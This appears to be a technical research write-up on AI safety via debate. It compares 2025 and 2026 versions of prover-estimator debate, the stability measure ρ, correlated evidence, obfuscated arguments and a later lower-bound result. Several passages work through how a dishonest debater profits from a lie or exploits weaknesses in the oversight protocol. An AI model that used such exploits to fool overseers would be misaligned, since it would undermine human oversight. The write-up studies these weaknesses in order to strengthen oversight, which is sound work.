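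One time in ten, the first nine draws all come out true, and B's conditional estimate for the tenth subclaim has to be 0. But the draws are not the real answers, and the tenth subclaim is true nine times in ten. A picks it, says that 0 is too low, and gains 0.9 on average. The rest of the time, one of the first nine draws comes out false, and B's estimate for the tenth subclaim is 1. A says that this is too high and gains 0.1 on average. A therefore earns an average of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per debate from a lie, even though A can't locate its flaw.

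B could protect itself by giving every subclaim a 90% chance regardless of the draws. But ten such subclaims all hold 35% of the time, so B would have to open at 35% for a claim that both debaters know to be false. A would then collect 35% of the opening reward with a wrong answer, whereas under the theorem B should be able to push that share as close to zero as it likes.

With marginal probabilities, B's estimate for any subclaim A picks is 0.9 whatever the draws were, so A gains nothing on average.

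The definition of stability then had to change too, because B has more freedom when only the marginal errors are limited than when the conditional errors are. Take a claim that needs two of its three subclaims, all of which are true. If every conditional error is at most 10%, the error in the claim is at most 2.8%. If only the marginal errors are limited to 10%, B can give each of the three pairs of subclaims a 5% chance of failing together, which raises the error in the claim to 15% and makes ρ 1.5.

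Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that can flip, because B can always say that a whole sensitive block is wrong with probability e. An argument can therefore at best keep doubts from growing between levels.

### What happened to independent evidence

The 2025 version also contained a result, Theorem 8.3, that majority votes can turn the argument into a stable one if each claim that people judge has enough independent pieces of evidence. The method comes from John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. A majority vote over several pieces of evidence determines each input to a step, a vote over several copies of that step determines each input to the next, and so on. With κ votes at each of d levels, every claim at the bottom needs κ^d independent pieces of evidence.

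The July 2026 version drops the theorem, and its construction no longer works as intended under the corrected definition. Suppose a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, and three pieces of evidence count as votes on each. B can say that two of the three votes on some subclaim fail together. Without the votes, ρ is 10. With them it is 15, and it approaches 20 as the number of votes grows. The votes also give each claim 30 branches instead of 10, so ρ falls relative to the size of the tree, but the debate takes more resources.

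*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post about the 2025 theorem, describes the same weakness from another angle. Suppose all the evidence relies on one flawed source, which is wrong with probability e. Each piece then has the same error rate, e, as an honest piece, so checking pieces one at a time finds nothing unusual. But the pieces are all wrong at the same time, so a majority vote over them is wrong with probability e no matter how many there are.

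The corrected definition allows for this because it covers every possible correlation. It removes the 2025 version's requirement to establish that pieces of evidence are independent, which the protocol could not check, but it also means that voting no longer makes doubts shrink.

Redundancy still helps when a claim rests on it directly, as in the drug example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people settle a question by adding up many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. This guess is plausible, but they have no theorem to replace the one they dropped, and they leave open which problems have stable arguments.

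### Comparing ρ with K

K and ρ both limit how much small errors can change a result. K applies to the whole run of M, on any input, with a fresh independent draw for every question, while ρ applies to a single claim, for answers close to the true ones, and allows the errors to be correlated.

The difference affects even simple rules. A two-thirds majority has a K near 6 because all the raters have to shift by about 1/6 to overturn it. In the drug example, the twenty unfavourable studies have fixed answers that already count against the claim, so B needs to doubt only the forty favourable ones, by 1/4 each, which gives a K of 4.

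If an argument is ρ-stable throughout and people misjudge each bottom claim with probability at most e, a full evaluation of the tree is wrong with probability at most ρ^d times e. So ρ^d bounds the effect of human error on the tree, much as K does for M. The true effect can be far smaller if the errors are independent. In a tree of three-way majorities where every subclaim is true, independent errors of 10% fall to 2.8% after one level and keep falling, while the bound of 1.5^d times 10% keeps rising.

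The 2023 protocol saves human work when K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps. If K is about ρ^d and T is about q^d, this condition becomes ρ below √q. The condition on ρ is an inference from the two theorems, and neither paper states it.

Theorem 6.1 of the 2026 paper gives the same threshold, because B's work grows with ρ^(2d+2) while the full tree grows with q^d.

Both terms are squared for a similar reason: the size of the judge's sample and the number of corrections to B's estimates both grow with the inverse square of the error allowed. But K² counts answers from people, whereas ρ^(2d+2) gives only an upper bound on B's computation. The match therefore shows where each guarantee stops being useful, but the two quantities aren't interchangeable.

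The table applies this to a three-level tree with nine subclaims per claim, which gives 729 claims at the bottom. The ρ⁶ column shows the part of B's computation that grows with depth.

| Rule | Subclaims that are true | ρ | ρ³ | ρ⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One must hold | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority must hold | 9 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 34 |
| Majority must hold | 6 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| Majority must hold | 5 | 5 | 125 | 15,625 |
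| All must hold | 9 | 9 | 729 | 531,441 |

By this measure, a two-thirds majority of nine neither saves nor adds computation. The comparison also omits the factor q · 2^(3q), which is about 1.2 billion when q is 9. Even with all nine subclaims true and a majority rule, the full tree would need more than twenty levels to exceed the bound on B's circuit. No real argument is that deep, so the theorem establishes how the computation grows but not that a debate of realistic size would save any.

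### Arguments that need every step

Beth Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, read the old definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. Barnes concluded that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, with ρ = q, but debating them then takes at least as much work as checking the whole tree, so the objection still applies.

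Barnes is also right that the protocol does not solve the problem of the original obfuscated arguments. If an honest argument and a dishonest one both need every step to be right, B can defeat both.

Brown-Cohen and Irving had already argued that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. The 2026 version repeats this, and the soundness half of its theorem supports it. This is a good reason not to fear the protocol, but it doesn't answer Barnes's point about honest arguments that lose. Irving agreed with Barnes that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is.

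A safe method that rejects too many good arguments may also go unused. A guarantee that bad contracts won't be approved is of little use to a developer who wants a sound one approved.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope, the first being that the problem may be rare. Obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and honest debaters might usually have a short, stable argument. There are counterexamples, such as a model that learned to translate a language without seeing paired texts, but they may be unusual. Barnes also suspected that the honest side in the 2019 and 2020 experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence.

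The other hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. A proof that a primality test works fails if any step is wrong, but a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. Nobody can tell as easily which interval contains a secret factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept the proof and reject the argument about intervals, although both are equally fragile as measured by ρ.

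Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would not cover every important question. The contract fits neither group, because every clause has to be sound and only people can judge whether it is.

How often stable arguments exist is an empirical question. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed testing it with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what is natural or standard. Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

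### The best possible dependence on sensitivity

Barnes remarked that what matters in the end is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. In October 2026, Li and colleagues worked out that rate. Chen, Li and Xun, who had repaired the 2025 definition, wrote the paper with Brown-Cohen. Their protocol drops B's probability estimates and works like this:

1. A answers the question, splits it into q subclaims and states an answer to each. If these answers don't imply A's answer to the question, A loses.
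2. B calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at A's stated answers. If it is above ρ, A loses.
3. B picks one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.
4. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. A wins if its stated answer matches the person's.

The odds in step 3 come from the dual of the sensitivity problem. B weights the subclaims so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible, then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. The minimum total equals the sensitivity, so it is at most ρ. If A's answer to the current claim is false, the subclaims A answered falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the answer. This block weighs at least 1 and the total is at most ρ, so B picks a falsely answered subclaim with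 probability at least 1/ρ. If A's answer to the top claim is false, B therefore reaches a false answer at the bottom, d levels down, with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

B only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not to know which subclaims are false. An honest A never loses if it can answer every subclaim and its splits stay within the limit.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a lie at least one time in 64, and 293 debates expose it with 99% probability. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. The work required also grows with ρ^d instead of ρ^(2d+2). A two-thirds majority of nine, which saved nothing over checking every claim under the earlier bound, now needs on the order of 27 debates for a tree of 729 claims.

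Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat the judge and an honest B as a single checker that sees the whole tree, can exchange any number of messages with A, and puts m questions to human judgement. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker can be right with probability 1 − ε only if m is at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d. In the example, the checker needs at least 63 questions to be 99% reliable.

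The proof uses a sensitive block of bottom claims that receives at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions. Such a block exists however the checker spreads its questions. Changing the answers in that block would change the right verdict, but a checker that asks few questions would usually not notice.

This lower bound is consistent with the 2023 protocol for fixed answers, in which the judge asks a person only one question, because the bound also counts B's own predictions of human answers. On this tree, the protocol still needs only one human answer, but B has to work through all q^d bottom claims to find the right question. The bound therefore applies to the total work of consulting human judgement, whether a person or a model does it. It assumes that the bottom claims are all different and that nobody can learn about human judgement except by asking. Li and colleagues consider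 it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest results on interactive proofs would require, but they hope that some milder relaxation might help.

The paper's oracle gives fixed answers. With a noisy judge, the number of debates needed again grows with a square, as the following calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates. Suppose people misjudge 5% of the bottom claims at random. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest A loses 5% of its debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 6.4%. Telling the two apart with a 1% risk of error either way takes about 5,900 debates, compared with 293 when the answers are fixed. The gap between the two loss rates shrinks with 1/ρ^d, so the number of debates grows with ρ^(2d), much as the judge's sample grows with K² in the 2023 protocol.

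Asking nine people about each final claim and taking the majority requires fewer human answers, about 2,600 for all 293 debates. An honest A would then have less than a 1% chance of losing even one debate, assuming that most people are right about each claim and make their mistakes independently.
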